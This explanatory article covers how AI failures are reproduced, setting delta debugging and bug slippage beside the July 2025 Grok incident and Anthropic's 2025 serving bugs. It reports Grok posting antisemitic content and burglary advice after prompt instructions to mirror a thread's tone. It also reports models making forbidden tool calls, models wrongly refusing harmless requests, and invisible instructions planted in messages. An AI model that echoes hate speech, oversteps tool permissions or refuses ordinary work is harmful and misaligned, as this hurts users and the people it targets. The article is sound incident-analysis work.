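# Reproducing AI Incidents: Simplified Tests Versus Full Deployment Conditions

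## How reproducing an AI failure can point to the wrong cause

When a deployed AI system fails, the people responsible for it usually try to reproduce the failure so they can study it, test explanations and check whether a repair works. Software engineers have done this for decades, habitually cutting the failing case down to the smallest version that still fails. For a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, engineers often reduce the case to a single question typed into a fresh conversation. The model may then answer correctly, or it may fail for a reason unconnected with the original incident. In the second case, an engineer who repairs what the short test exposed will leave the original fault in place.

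### What goes into one response

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software draws one of them. Those probabilities depend on all the text the model has received, and the person typing into a chat window supplies only a small part of that text. Take an invented airline chatbot. A customer has cancelled a trip because of illness and wants her money back. The request behind the chatbot's reply has these parts:

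| Part | What it holds in the invented example |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The airline's standing instructions, which the customer never sees: be courteous, answer fare questions from the policy pages |
| Tool definitions | A description of one tool, a search over the airline's policy pages, and how to call it |
| Conversation history | The earlier turns about her booking and her illness, including the chatbot's own replies |
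| User's message | Her latest question, whether she can have a refund |
| Tool output | The text of the policy page that the search returned |
| Sampling settings | A temperature of 1.0, which governs how freely the software draws less likely tokens |
| Model version | The exact set of weights, the numbers fixed in training, that answered her |
| Serving system | The hardware, compiled code and routing that ran the model and returned its answer |

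The rows from the system prompt down to the tool output make up the *complete input*, which is everything the model received for this one response. In some systems, it also includes documents that the surrounding software retrieves and inserts automatically. The remaining rows describe how the model ran.

An investigator reproducing a failure can easily lose parts of the original conversation without noticing. By default, the programming interface for Claude, Anthropic's model family, keeps nothing between requests, so the developer's software resends the whole conversation with each new message, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. That history can include the model's earlier reasoning and tool calls, which the software must send back unchanged during tool use. But developers can also write the model's earlier replies by hand, so an investigator who rebuilds a conversation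 from memory can get a fluent answer even if the rebuilt history differs from the original.

Dropping the tools also changes the model's prompt, as well as what it can do. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that when a request includes tools, the API builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool configuration and the developer's own instructions. Without the tools, the model receives different text from the first line on, even in a conversation where it would never have called one.

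Setting the temperature near 0 makes a model choose the most likely token almost every time. Repeated tests may still differ, because even a temperature of 0 does not give fully deterministic results, as Anthropic warned in its 2025 reference. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 accept only the default temperature, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. The guide also calls Opus 5 a "drop-in upgrade" for Opus 4.8, but a request that omits the thinking setting runs without a reasoning stage on Opus 4.8 and with one on Opus 5. Changing only the model's name in such a request therefore changes both the model and whether it reasons first.

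### Full replay and reduced reproduction

A *full replay* runs the same model version on the complete input, with the original settings and the tools in their original state. For the airline, the search must return the same page it returned on the day of the failure, even if the website has since changed. A *reduced reproduction* is an attempt to make the failure recur with some of those conditions removed or replaced.

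Because a model's output is partly random, a single run provides little evidence, whether it uses a simplified test or full deployment conditions. Investigators can measure the *failure rate*, the share of repeated runs under the same conditions that show the failure. But they want to identify the *mechanism*, the causal process that produced the failure, which may lie in the input, the surrounding software or the model's internal computation. Quite different mechanisms can produce the same failure rate, which is the main reason a reproduction can point to the wrong cause.

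Sometimes nobody can run a full replay. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the complete inputs, the exact model version and runtime details such as temperature among the things an investigator needs to reconstruct an incident. The paper explains that these are often missing because incident reports may include only redacted logs to protect personal data, and because Anthropic by default kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days. The model itself may also be unavailable, since all requests to retired Claude models fail. An outside investigator may therefore have only a reduced version of the incident to test.

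Engineers who have the complete input still tend to shorten it. *Notes on Test-Case Reduction* (MacIver, 2019), which draws on years of building tools that do this automatically, gives several reasons. Small cases run faster and are easier to read, and an engineer can send one to another company without exposing internal data. Reduction also merges duplicates, because many bug reports that look different reduce to the same case. Most importantly, it narrows the search for the fault, because once no part can be deleted without losing the failure, every remaining part is in some way essential to it. With language models, shorter inputs also save money, since providers charge by the token and an investigator may need hundreds of runs.

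All of this rests on an assumption that engineers rarely state: the shortened case fails for the same reason as the original.

### Delta debugging and bug slippage

The standard method for shortening a failing case is *delta debugging*. Zeller developed it in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* while volunteers were simplifying bug reports for the Mozilla web browser by hand, with more than 370 reports waiting. He noticed that a bug report should be as specific as possible, so that an engineer can recreate the circumstances, but that this conflicts with the need to make a test case as simple as possible, so that it covers the most general circumstances.

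Zeller's algorithm starts with a failing input and a test that shows whether an input fails. It splits the input into two pieces and tests each alone. If one fails, the algorithm starts again on that piece. If neither does, it cuts the input into smaller pieces, then tests each piece alone and the whole input without that piece. If any of these shorter inputs fails, the algorithm continues from it. The search stops when the pieces are single elements and removing any one of them leaves an input that no longer fails. Zeller calls this result *1-minimal*. It may not be the smallest failing input, because removing two elements together might still leave an input that fails.

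For an input of *n* elements, the search takes at most *n*² + 3*n* tests. When a single element causes the failure and every subset containing it fails, 2 log₂ *n* tests are enough. The method can be quick in practice. One web page of 896 lines crashed Mozilla whenever a user printed it, and 57 tests reduced the page to one line. Further cutting left only the tag that draws a selection menu.

Reproducing a failure can point to the wrong cause if the test for that failure is too loose. Zeller crashed old Unix utilities with random characters and then shortened the inputs, at first counting any crash as the original failure. Because a shortened input might crash the program somewhere else, he repeated the work with a stricter test that also required the crash to match the original *backtrace*, the record of which functions were running when the program crashed. One 10,000-character input to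 the typesetting program troff shrank to 3 characters under the loose test but only to 393 under the strict one, so the 3-character input had evidently crashed the program in a different way.

Shortening a program that triggers one bug can produce a program that triggers a different one. Chen, Groce and colleagues named this *bug slippage* in *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* (2013) and measured it. They generated thousands of random programs that broke either GCC, a compiler for the C language, or SpiderMonkey, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Firefox browser, and shortened them automatically. To find out which bug each program triggered, they tried to build a copy of the software for each of the 74 known bugs with only that bug fixed, then checked which fix changed the program's behavior. Where they could not make a clean patch, they classified the programs by hand. Slippage was rare in GCC,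 with one case among 2,501 crashing programs and 15 among 1,298 that made the compiler silently produce wrong code. In SpiderMonkey, however, 23% of the shortened programs triggered a different bug from the original.

Their explanation is a plausible hypothesis. Reduction repeatedly shortens a failing program, and if a shorter version triggers a different bug, the reducer can end up preserving that bug instead of the original. This is more likely in buggier software, and SpiderMonkey 1.6 was much buggier than GCC 4.3.0.

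Slippage also seems to depend on how aggressively the tool cuts. In *Mitigating (and Exploiting) Test Reduction Slippage* (2016), Holmes, Groce and Alipour retested the SpiderMonkey programs with a milder reducer that deleted only whole lines, and found slippage in just 3 of 113. They attribute the difference to the more aggressive tool in the earlier work, which had cut programs of over 100 kilobytes to an average of 68 bytes. They also suspect that slippage favors faults that are easy to trigger, though they say there is no hard data on this. If they are right, slippage is a danger when reproducing AI incidents. Replacing a long conversation, including its tools and documents, with one typed question is a very aggressive reduction, and almost any question can trigger a language model to make things up.

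Researchers have begun to use delta debugging on prompts. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies it to the worked examples that developers include in a prompt. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply it to harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In one of their examples, a model refuses to explain how to kill a background Python process. The search isolates the word "kill", and the model answers when the word is changed to "terminate". Because parts of a prompt interact and different subsets can trigger a refusal through different mechanisms, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues describe the surviving fragment as a minimal *sufficient* trigger, not the unique root cause.

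In a further experiment, they returned to the full prompt and rewrote only the fragment. This cut wrongful refusals by about 69%, averaged over the benchmarks, so the fragments usually did matter in the original setting. The remaining refusals might mean that the rewriting was poor, or that something else in the prompt was also triggering a refusal.

There are other ways to guard against slippage. The tool in *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) accepts a shorter test only if the same call exposes the bug, in the same modes and with the same pattern of symptoms. *SEDCoT* (2026), a system that uses a language model to translate old COBOL programs, tries to repair a bug on the full input for several rounds and shortens the input only in the last one, because a plain pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish between causes. Holmes and colleagues suggest producing several different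 reductions of each failing test. In their experiments on a small program with planted bugs, the better of their two methods recovered the original fault in an average of 56% of the cases where a single reduction had lost it.

The best of these safeguards, requiring a strict match on symptoms, works poorly for language models. Chen and colleagues found slippage easy to avoid when a bug produces a clear symptom, such as a failed check at a known line of code, and hard to avoid when the compiler silently emits wrong code. A chatbot's false statement is like the silent bugs. It has no line number or backtrace, and two unrelated mechanisms can produce the same sentence.

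### What a reduced reproduction can show

When an investigator strips a failing case down and runs it many times, the failure may vanish. At least one of the removed conditions then probably mattered, and the investigator can put them back one at a time to find out which. The main risk is that a busy team files the incident as impossible to reproduce. If the failure instead recurs from the same mechanism, the shortened version is more useful for studying the failure than the original.

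When a short test reproduces the failure through a different mechanism, the result looks like a success to the investigator. The symptom is back and the case is short, so there is no obvious reason to keep looking. A repair aimed at the mechanism in the short test then makes that test pass, which seems to confirm the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues could count their slipped cases only because they had established the true bug behind each program, and they remark that slippage is normally difficult to recognize without that knowledge. Someone investigating a new incident does not have it, because the purpose of the investigation is to find the true cause.

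Engineers can make a similar mistake when they search backwards through software versions for the one that introduced a fault. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, the search may stop at a version that failed in a different way, leading engineers to fix a different defect from the one they were looking for.

### The refund that does not exist

In the invented airline example, whose numbers are also invented, the chatbot promised the customer a refund that the airline does not offer. A full replay repeats the false promise in 60 of 200 runs (30%), because the search tool returned an outdated policy page from when such refunds existed and the model repeated its contents. When an engineer asks only the bare question, with no system prompt, history or search tool, the false promise appears in 8 of 200 runs (4%), because the model has no policy to go on and guesses.

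| | Full replay | Bare question |
|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 60 of 200 | 8 of 200 |
| After correcting the policy page | 6 of 200 | Not run: no page involved |
| After training the model to admit ignorance | 58 of 200 | 1 of 200 |

Suppose the engineer tests only the bare question and counts the incident as reproduced after one false promise. At a failure rate of 4%, fifty attempts have about an 87% chance of producing at least one. The engineer correctly sees that the model is guessing and has it trained to say when it does not know. Failures on the bare question fall from 8 to 1, so the problem looks fixed. But customers would hardly notice the change, because full replay still fails in 58 of 200 runs, down from 60, a difference chance could easily explain. The training does not help here because it covers questions the model has no answer to, and the outdated page supplies an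 answer.

Correcting only the page reduces the full-replay failures from 60 to 6. This is an *ablation*, a test that removes or neutralizes one element to see whether the failure rate changes, and it links about nine-tenths of the failures to the page. Chen and colleagues did much the same when they repaired one bug at a time and reran the failing programs. The remaining 6 failures are close to the number that guessing produced on the bare question, but that doesn't show they are also guesses, since the model now has a correct page in its input and may be misreading it.

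The engineer found a real defect. Some customers will ask about a policy that the search cannot find, and the training helps them. Holmes and colleagues make the same point about software, where slippage can reveal a fault that nobody was looking for. The engineer makes an error only by closing the original incident on the basis of this defect.

Two clues were available before anyone repaired anything. The first was the gap between the 30% and 4% failure rates, which would have been hidden by recording only whether the failure recurred. The gap shows that the missing conditions mattered, although equal rates would not have shown that the mechanisms were the same. The second was the wording of the chatbot's promises, the closest available substitute for a backtrace. Answers that follow the outdated page should repeat its particular terms, such as the claim deadline or the share of the fare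 returned, whereas guesses should vary from run to run.

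## Grok's extremist posts in July 2025: system prompts

The engineer in the airline example could read the chatbot's complete input and find the outdated page in it. When Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began praising Hitler in July 2025, people outside the company could read only part of its input, including the system prompt that xAI published. According to xAI, that prompt did not contain the instructions that caused the posts.

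### Sixteen hours

Users of X, Musk's social network, can get a public reply from Grok by typing "@grok" in a post. In May 2025, Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

*Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that xAI uploaded a completely rewritten prompt on July 6. One new instruction was that Grok's responses "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided the claims were well substantiated.

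At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI changed some code upstream of the bot. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism". It also advised users on how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a lawyer in Minnesota. xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the update, and published its explanation on July 12.

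### Competing explanations

Reporters first looked to the published prompt for an explanation. On the morning of July 8, while the new code was still running, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that Lucas Hansen, a programmer and cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, thought xAI's changes to the prompt had moved Grok's answers to the right. The story covered replies such as one that called electing more Democrats "detrimental". Once the Hitler posts spread, commentators used the same prompt to explain them. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes 'MechaHitler,' Twitter Becomes X* said that two of the published lines "seemed to set it off". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quoted Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, as saying that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these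 systems respond".

Musk offered a different explanation on July 9, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. On July 12, xAI blamed the code update, which had added eleven instructions that the company had previously retired. These instructions described Grok as "maximally based" (internet slang for unapologetically frank) and told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

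Musk's explanation is consistent with xAI's, since a bot that copies the tone of a post will tend to go along with whoever wrote it. The reporters' explanation conflicts with xAI's because it attributes Grok's posts to a different text.

Some observers doubted that a line in a prompt could have caused the posts. *No, Grok, No*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong on July 9, argued that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced similar posts. It considered fine-tuning (further training of the model itself) the most likely cause. It also cited another user's observation that xAI had recently removed lines telling Grok to be cautious about X posts and search results.

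None of these explanations fits all the public evidence. The timing supports xAI's, because the "politically incorrect" line had been public for about a day before the code update, and the worst posts came after the update. But The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* described antisemitic stereotypes about Hollywood that Grok had posted before xAI published the new prompt, so the appended instructions can't account for everything. The burglary advice fits Musk's explanation better than the reporters', since it is hardly a "politically incorrect" claim. However, Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) noted that some of the Nazi references came without prompting.

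### What an outsider could test

If an outsider had run the published prompt through xAI's API and Grok had never mentioned Hitler, she might have concluded that the training was at fault rather than the prompt. By xAI's account she would have been wrong, because the published prompt lacked the lines that xAI blamed. If Grok's answers had moved to the right, she might have accepted the reporters' explanation. That could also have been wrong, because a line in a prompt can shift a chatbot's politics without making it call itself MechaHitler.

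The New York Times ran a similar test. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had published at different times. By July 11, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A version without those prompts gave much more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the published prompts changed Grok's politics. The Decoder also blames the "politically incorrect" line for the Hitler posts, but the Times experiment can't test that. The reporters sent survey questions through the interface without a thread of hostile posts, and they used the published prompts rather than the combination of instructions running on July 8. The May prompt did include one of the eleven appended instructions, to be "extremely skeptical", but xAI did not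 name that one as a cause.

Comparing prompts works better when the tester has both versions. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tried a method for auditing ideological bias on Grok 4's published prompt and on a copy deliberately tilted toward a conservative Christian worldview. It reports that the method appears to work on a prompt of that length and complexity. In July, only xAI had the prompt that was actually running.

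Testing the bare model would have narrowed down the cause a little. The LessWrong essay relays reports that the private version of Grok, which users open in its own tab, had behaved normally, and xAI said the incident had affected none of its other services. The cause was therefore probably specific to the public bot. But the public bot had its own prompt and surrounding threads, and an outsider could not rule out that it also ran a differently trained model.

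The fix didn't show which explanation was right either. On the night of July 8, as Saeedy found in the GitHub logs, xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt. It also deleted the eleven appended instructions, so the end of the posts fits both explanations equally well. The "politically incorrect" line soon came back, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"* quotes a revised version that asks for empirical evidence. Its return isn't a clean test of the reporters' explanation, because by then xAI had also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 and added an instruction to treat the views of X users as biased.

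A week after the incident, an outsider could have reproduced the symptom by asking Grok 4 for its surname, which it sometimes gave as "MechaHitler". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, quotes xAI's explanation that the model has no surname, so it searched the web and found the viral meme about the earlier incident. The newer model therefore produced the same word through a different mechanism, which could not have existed on July 8 because the meme did not exist yet. Chen and colleagues measured this problem, called bug slippage, in compilers.

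Asking a chatbot for its own prompt is also unreliable. When Grok 4 Heavy, another version of the model, produced text resembling a system prompt, Willison could not tell whether it was that version's prompt or the ordinary Grok 4 prompt found through a search.

### xAI's ablation

xAI could run the real prompt and take lines out of it. Its statement says that staff "conducted multiple ablations and experiments" on the appended instructions and identified three lines as responsible:

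- "You tell it like it is", and are not afraid of offending people who are politically correct.
- "Understand the tone, context and language of the post", and reflect that in the response.
- "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and don't repeat what the post already contains.

According to xAI, these lines sometimes led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging. They also led it to reinforce any leanings users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread. xAI attributes a specific effect to only one line, the instruction about tone, which it says made Grok follow earlier posts in the thread when it should have refused.

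This is the most direct published evidence about the cause, but the statement gives no failure rates, number of runs or test posts. It doesn't explain what counted as an undesired response, or whether staff removed the lines one at a time or together. It also doesn't report how often Grok failed with all eleven instructions removed, or with only the three named lines put back. Without these two controls, nobody outside xAI can tell whether the three lines were enough to cause the failure or did so only in combination with the other eight or the published prompt.

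The exact wording of the instructions is uncertain. In xAI's list of appended instructions, one line begins "You tell like it is", but in its list of the instructions it blamed, the same line begins "You tell it like it is". xAI's statement also refers to an instruction to "follow the tone and context", a phrase that appears in neither list. These small differences matter to someone rerunning the experiment, who needs the text the model received.

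After the ablation, xAI deleted all eleven instructions, not just the three, and simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. This comes close to a full replay. xAI says the tests confirmed that the problem was gone, but again gives no numbers. Because xAI had also reworked the rest of the bot's software, the tests show at most that the whole set of changes worked.

Using the original threads was still the right choice, because the effect of an instruction to reflect a post's tone depends on the post. A model that gives a friendly answer to a question about recipes may respond to a string of Nazi jokes with another Nazi joke. The surrounding posts are therefore part of the cause, and the failure rate depends on which threads the tester picks. A sample of ordinary posts could give a rate near zero even if a few kinds of thread failed almost every time.

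The threads also changed as the day went on. xAI switched the bot off because of what it called "increased abusive usage", and each of Grok's replies became part of the thread that the next user saw. CBS News observed that Grok several times admitted it had misidentified the person it called Cindy Steinberg, then went back to making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. Mere compliance doesn't easily explain this, but the changing threads may, because a correction does not delete the earlier posts, and a bot told to match their tone might keep matching it. Outsiders could not always recover those posts in full because, according to the LessWrong essay, messages to Grok can carry invisible instructions that a screenshot doesn't show.

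### When two instructions act together

Removing one line at a time can mislead even an investigator who has the whole prompt. Take an invented chatbot whose system prompt contains line A, which asks for blunt opinions, and line B, which asks it to match the user's tone. The engineers test all four combinations on the same set of hostile threads and get these invented failure rates:

| | Without line B | With line B |
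|---|---|---|
| Without line A | 1% | 3% |
| With line A | 2% | 40% |

An engineer who deletes only line A from the full prompt sees the failure rate drop from 40% to 3% and concludes that line A caused the failures. A colleague who deletes only line B sees the rate drop to 2% and concludes that line B caused them. Both measurements are sound, but the reductions credited to the two lines, 37 and 38 percentage points, add up to more than the original 40%.

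An outsider who instead adds one line at a time to an empty prompt finds almost no effect. Line A raises the failure rate from 1% to 2%, and line B raises it from 1% to 3%. In 200 runs of each version, that means about 2 failures with the empty prompt, 4 with line A and 6 with line B. Chance could easily produce differences this small, so she would conclude that neither line was responsible.

Statisticians call the missing piece an *interaction*. If the two effects simply added up, both lines together would give 1 + 1 + 2 = 4%. The interaction is the gap between that prediction and the real rate:

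40 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 36 percentage points.

Nearly all of the failures come from the two lines in combination, so neither can be singled out as the cause. Deleting either one fixes the problem, but the other remains, so the failure may return if someone later adds a line similar to the deleted one.

The opposite pattern is harder to notice. If either line alone were enough to produce a 40% failure rate, deleting only A or only B would change nothing, so an engineer testing single deletions would conclude that both were harmless. Zeller's delta debugging handles the first pattern because it keeps every element whose removal ends the failure, so it would keep both A and B. In the second pattern, it would discard one of the two lines, and the engineer might never learn that the discarded line was dangerous.

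Testing every combination avoids both mistakes, but the number of replies needed grows quickly. Eleven instructions have 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, which at 200 runs each means 409,600 replies. Deleting each instruction and then each pair takes only 66 altered prompts, or 13,200 replies. Once a search has narrowed the possible causes to three instructions, testing all eight combinations takes 1,600 replies. xAI may have run such a test on its three lines, but it didn't mention one in its statement.

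Researchers still use single deletions to define the cause of an output. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tests whether a model can identify the part of a prompt that most affects its answer. To find the correct answer, the researchers delete each of three parts in turn, sample five replies each time, and choose the part whose deletion changes the reply most often. In one arithmetic problem, deleting an instruction to report a smaller number than the true result changed none of the five replies. But when they deleted the request for a unit conversion instead, one of the five replies followed the smaller-number instruction and gave 30, while the others gave 60. One reply is weak evidence, but it suggests that the instruction could affect the output and that the rest of the prompt was masking its effect.

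*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses a fuller design to test which part of a harmful request determines whether an AI agent allows it. The researchers split each of 147 requests into a topic, a requested action and a detail that makes it more specific, then tested all eight combinations of original and neutralized parts. They measured the effect of the action by averaging over all four combinations of the other two parts, and calculated interactions with the same sum as above. An investigator could apply this design to Grok by using two suspect prompt lines and the presence of hate speech in the thread as the three factors.

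### Measured effects of system prompts

Interactions of this size do occur in real models. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested language models as email assistants that had to decide, without human review, whether to open the links in a message or block them. One experiment varied two things independently: whether the system prompt was neutral or stressed security, and whether the task wording sent with each email did. The emails stayed the same and the temperature was 0. Converted from Litvak's detection rates, the shares of phishing emails that the models let through were:

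| System prompt | Task wording | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 47.2% | 54.9% |
| Neutral | Security | 32.6% | 28.9% |
| Security | Neutral | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Security | Security | 14.3% | 6.9% |

The security wording cut Gemini 3 Flash's failures by 14.6 percentage points under the neutral system prompt but added 12.8 points under the security prompt. The average effect is only 0.9 points, which makes the wording look irrelevant. An investigator who tested it with the wrong system prompt would get both the size and direction of the effect wrong.

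These figures count only the phishing emails that got through. In the wider benchmark, eleven models given a security-first prompt also blocked an average of 57% of legitimate emails, so part of the improvement may come from blocking emails indiscriminately. The reversal is harder to dismiss because it appears in both models.

In the experiment closest to the Grok update, *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) appended extra instructions to an existing prompt, as xAI's faulty code had done. Six models received simulated tools in fields such as medicine and finance, along with requests for data that they should not touch. The base system prompt was the same in all three conditions. One condition added nothing to it, another added a short passage telling the model to check authorization first, and the last added a passage encouraging the model to call tools freely. Each model had about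 756 runs per condition.

GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden tool call in 69% of runs with no addition, 27% with the safety passage and 84% with the encouragement to use tools. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rates were 20%, 5% and 26%. A few sentences can greatly change a failure rate, as Anthropic also found in 2026 with a verbosity instruction in Claude Code, its programming tool. The size of the change depends on the model, which weakens the LessWrong essay's argument because it relies on how ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have reacted to Grok's line.

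DeepSeek V3.2 reacted in the opposite direction from the other five models. Encouraging it to use tools lowered its failure rate from 79% to 50%, mostly because it used tools in fewer runs. In the transcripts, the share of runs with no tool call rose from 7% to 35%, and a model that calls no tools cannot make a forbidden call. Among the runs in which it did call a tool, failures fell only from 86% to 78%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why encouragement made DeepSeek use its tools less.

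## Claude's degraded answers in August and September 2025: model version, hardware and sampling

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began getting worse answers to the same kinds of prompts they had always sent. The faults were in the serving system that ran the model, whereas Grok's failures followed a change to the text that the model received. An investigator could therefore have resent the full text of a bad Claude conversation to the same model and received a good answer.

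### Three faults at once

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own API or through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, described three bugs that overlapped for about a week:

| Fault | Models affected | Period | Effect |
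|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, with later fixes on the cloud services | Worse answers |
| Corrupted output on TPUs | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28; August 25 to September 2 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler fault on TPUs | Haiku 3.5, probably also Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 | From August 25 or 26 to September 4 (Haiku 3.5) and September 12 (Opus 3) | The most probable token sometimes missing |

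The misrouting sent ordinary short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that accepts up to a million tokens of input. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. McAllister does not explain why those servers answered short requests badly. In a discussion thread, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), one commenter guessed that the servers compressed the model's stored working data, but nobody in the thread could check.

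Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Commenters in the thread argued over whether this made the problem large or small, and both sides had a point, because a fault that is rare per request can still affect a large share of users. Even without stickiness, a user who sends 45 messages at a misrouting rate of 0.8% has a 30% chance of hitting a wrong server at least once.

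Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. An outsider who tested Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI could have run thousands of prompts, found nothing wrong and concluded that the complaints were imaginary. One commenter who used Claude Code through Vertex AI had noticed no decline.

On September 9, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two bugs. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug, and it did not describe three separate bugs until September 17. The log and the post-mortem also differ by about a day on when the compiler bug began and ended, which matters to anyone matching an old failure to a bug by date.

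### How the most probable token went missing

The compiler fault shows how a small, correct test can lead experienced engineers to remove the wrong thing.

Claude's software picked each token by *top-p sampling*. This method ranks the candidate tokens by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their total reaches a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999, and draws only from those. This excludes the many very unlikely tokens that would produce nonsense. Ranking takes time because the model is too large for one chip, so the software has to compare probabilities across dozens of chips. Anthropic therefore used a fast approximation of *top-k*, an operation that finds the k most probable tokens. The approximation was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens.

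A separate problem came from rounding. The model computed probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format, but the TPU's processors work natively with 32 bits, so XLA, the compiler that translates the code into TPU instructions, converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. As a result, two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could identify different ones.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, two tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4005. The first is larger at 32 bits, but both round to 0.4004 in bf16. Suppose one step records the maximum as 0.4012 and the next keeps only tokens whose rounded values reach that maximum. The second step then discards the most probable token because its rounded value, 0.4004, is below 0.4012.

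In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they merged a minimized test showing that the precision mismatch caused the dropped tokens. On August 26 they deployed new sampling code to fix the mismatch, and removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed.

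But the approximate top-k operation itself sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain model configurations and certain sizes of *batch*, the group of requests that a server processes together. The old workaround had been hiding this fault as well. The minimized test correctly showed the mismatch but did not include this second cause of the same symptom, so the repair fixed the mismatch and exposed users to the top-k fault.

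The same prompt could work once and fail the next time because the operation's result depended on batch size. A user cannot control how many other people's requests share the server. When she resends her prompt a few seconds later, the operation runs on a differently shaped block of numbers and may return the right answer.

The result also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether the engineers had turned on debugging tools. McAllister does not say why the tools mattered, but a likely reason is that a compiler optimizes neighboring operations together. A tool that reads out an intermediate value forces the compiler to keep that value, perhaps at a different precision, and to arrange the surrounding steps differently. The engineer then inspects a slightly different program from the one that failed. The hardware mattered too, since the test case Anthropic sent to the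 XLA team gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic eventually replaced approximate top-k with the exact version and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. This was reasonable, because failing to reproduce such an erratic fault is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The repair also slightly changes which tokens fall inside the top-p threshold, so replaying an older conversation on the repaired servers means sampling from a slightly different set of tokens.

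### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problem

In a passage Willison quotes, Anthropic wrote that "the evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting." One reason it gave was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For instance, a programming assistant may correct a syntax error after seeing the error message, and a benchmark that scores only the finished program would record a success.

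Averaging also hides a fault like this. If a wrong server lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points on the requests it handles, sending 0.8% of requests there lowers the average score by 0.16 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with accuracy near 80%, chance moves the score by about 1.3 points from one run to the next. At the peak, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the average would fall by 3.2 points. That is enough to raise suspicion, but only if someone ran the benchmark on the public servers during that hour. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

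Some outside engineers thought Anthropic was drawing the wrong lesson. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who noticed that unit tests, the small automatic checks of individual pieces of code, seemed to be missing. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its output, so it would not have flagged a wrong result. His criticism is fair, since a test that compared approximate with exact top-k over a range of batch sizes might have caught the bug before release. However, that test would have had to run on TPUs, with the same neighboring operations as the live service.

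Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. As a result, engineers often had no failing conversations to run on the servers, and users could not see the servers to investigate the failures themselves.

The reports that arrived contradicted one another because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to its traffic. Many users suspected that the company was secretly running a cheaper version of the model. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and the detail in its account makes the denial credible. But the compiler fault did depend on batch size, which changes with the number of people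 using the service, so users who found Claude worse at some hours could have been noticing a real effect that Anthropic did not intend.

The same confusion arose again in 2026, when Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to separate changes that had affected different parts of the traffic at different times.

### One name, several systems

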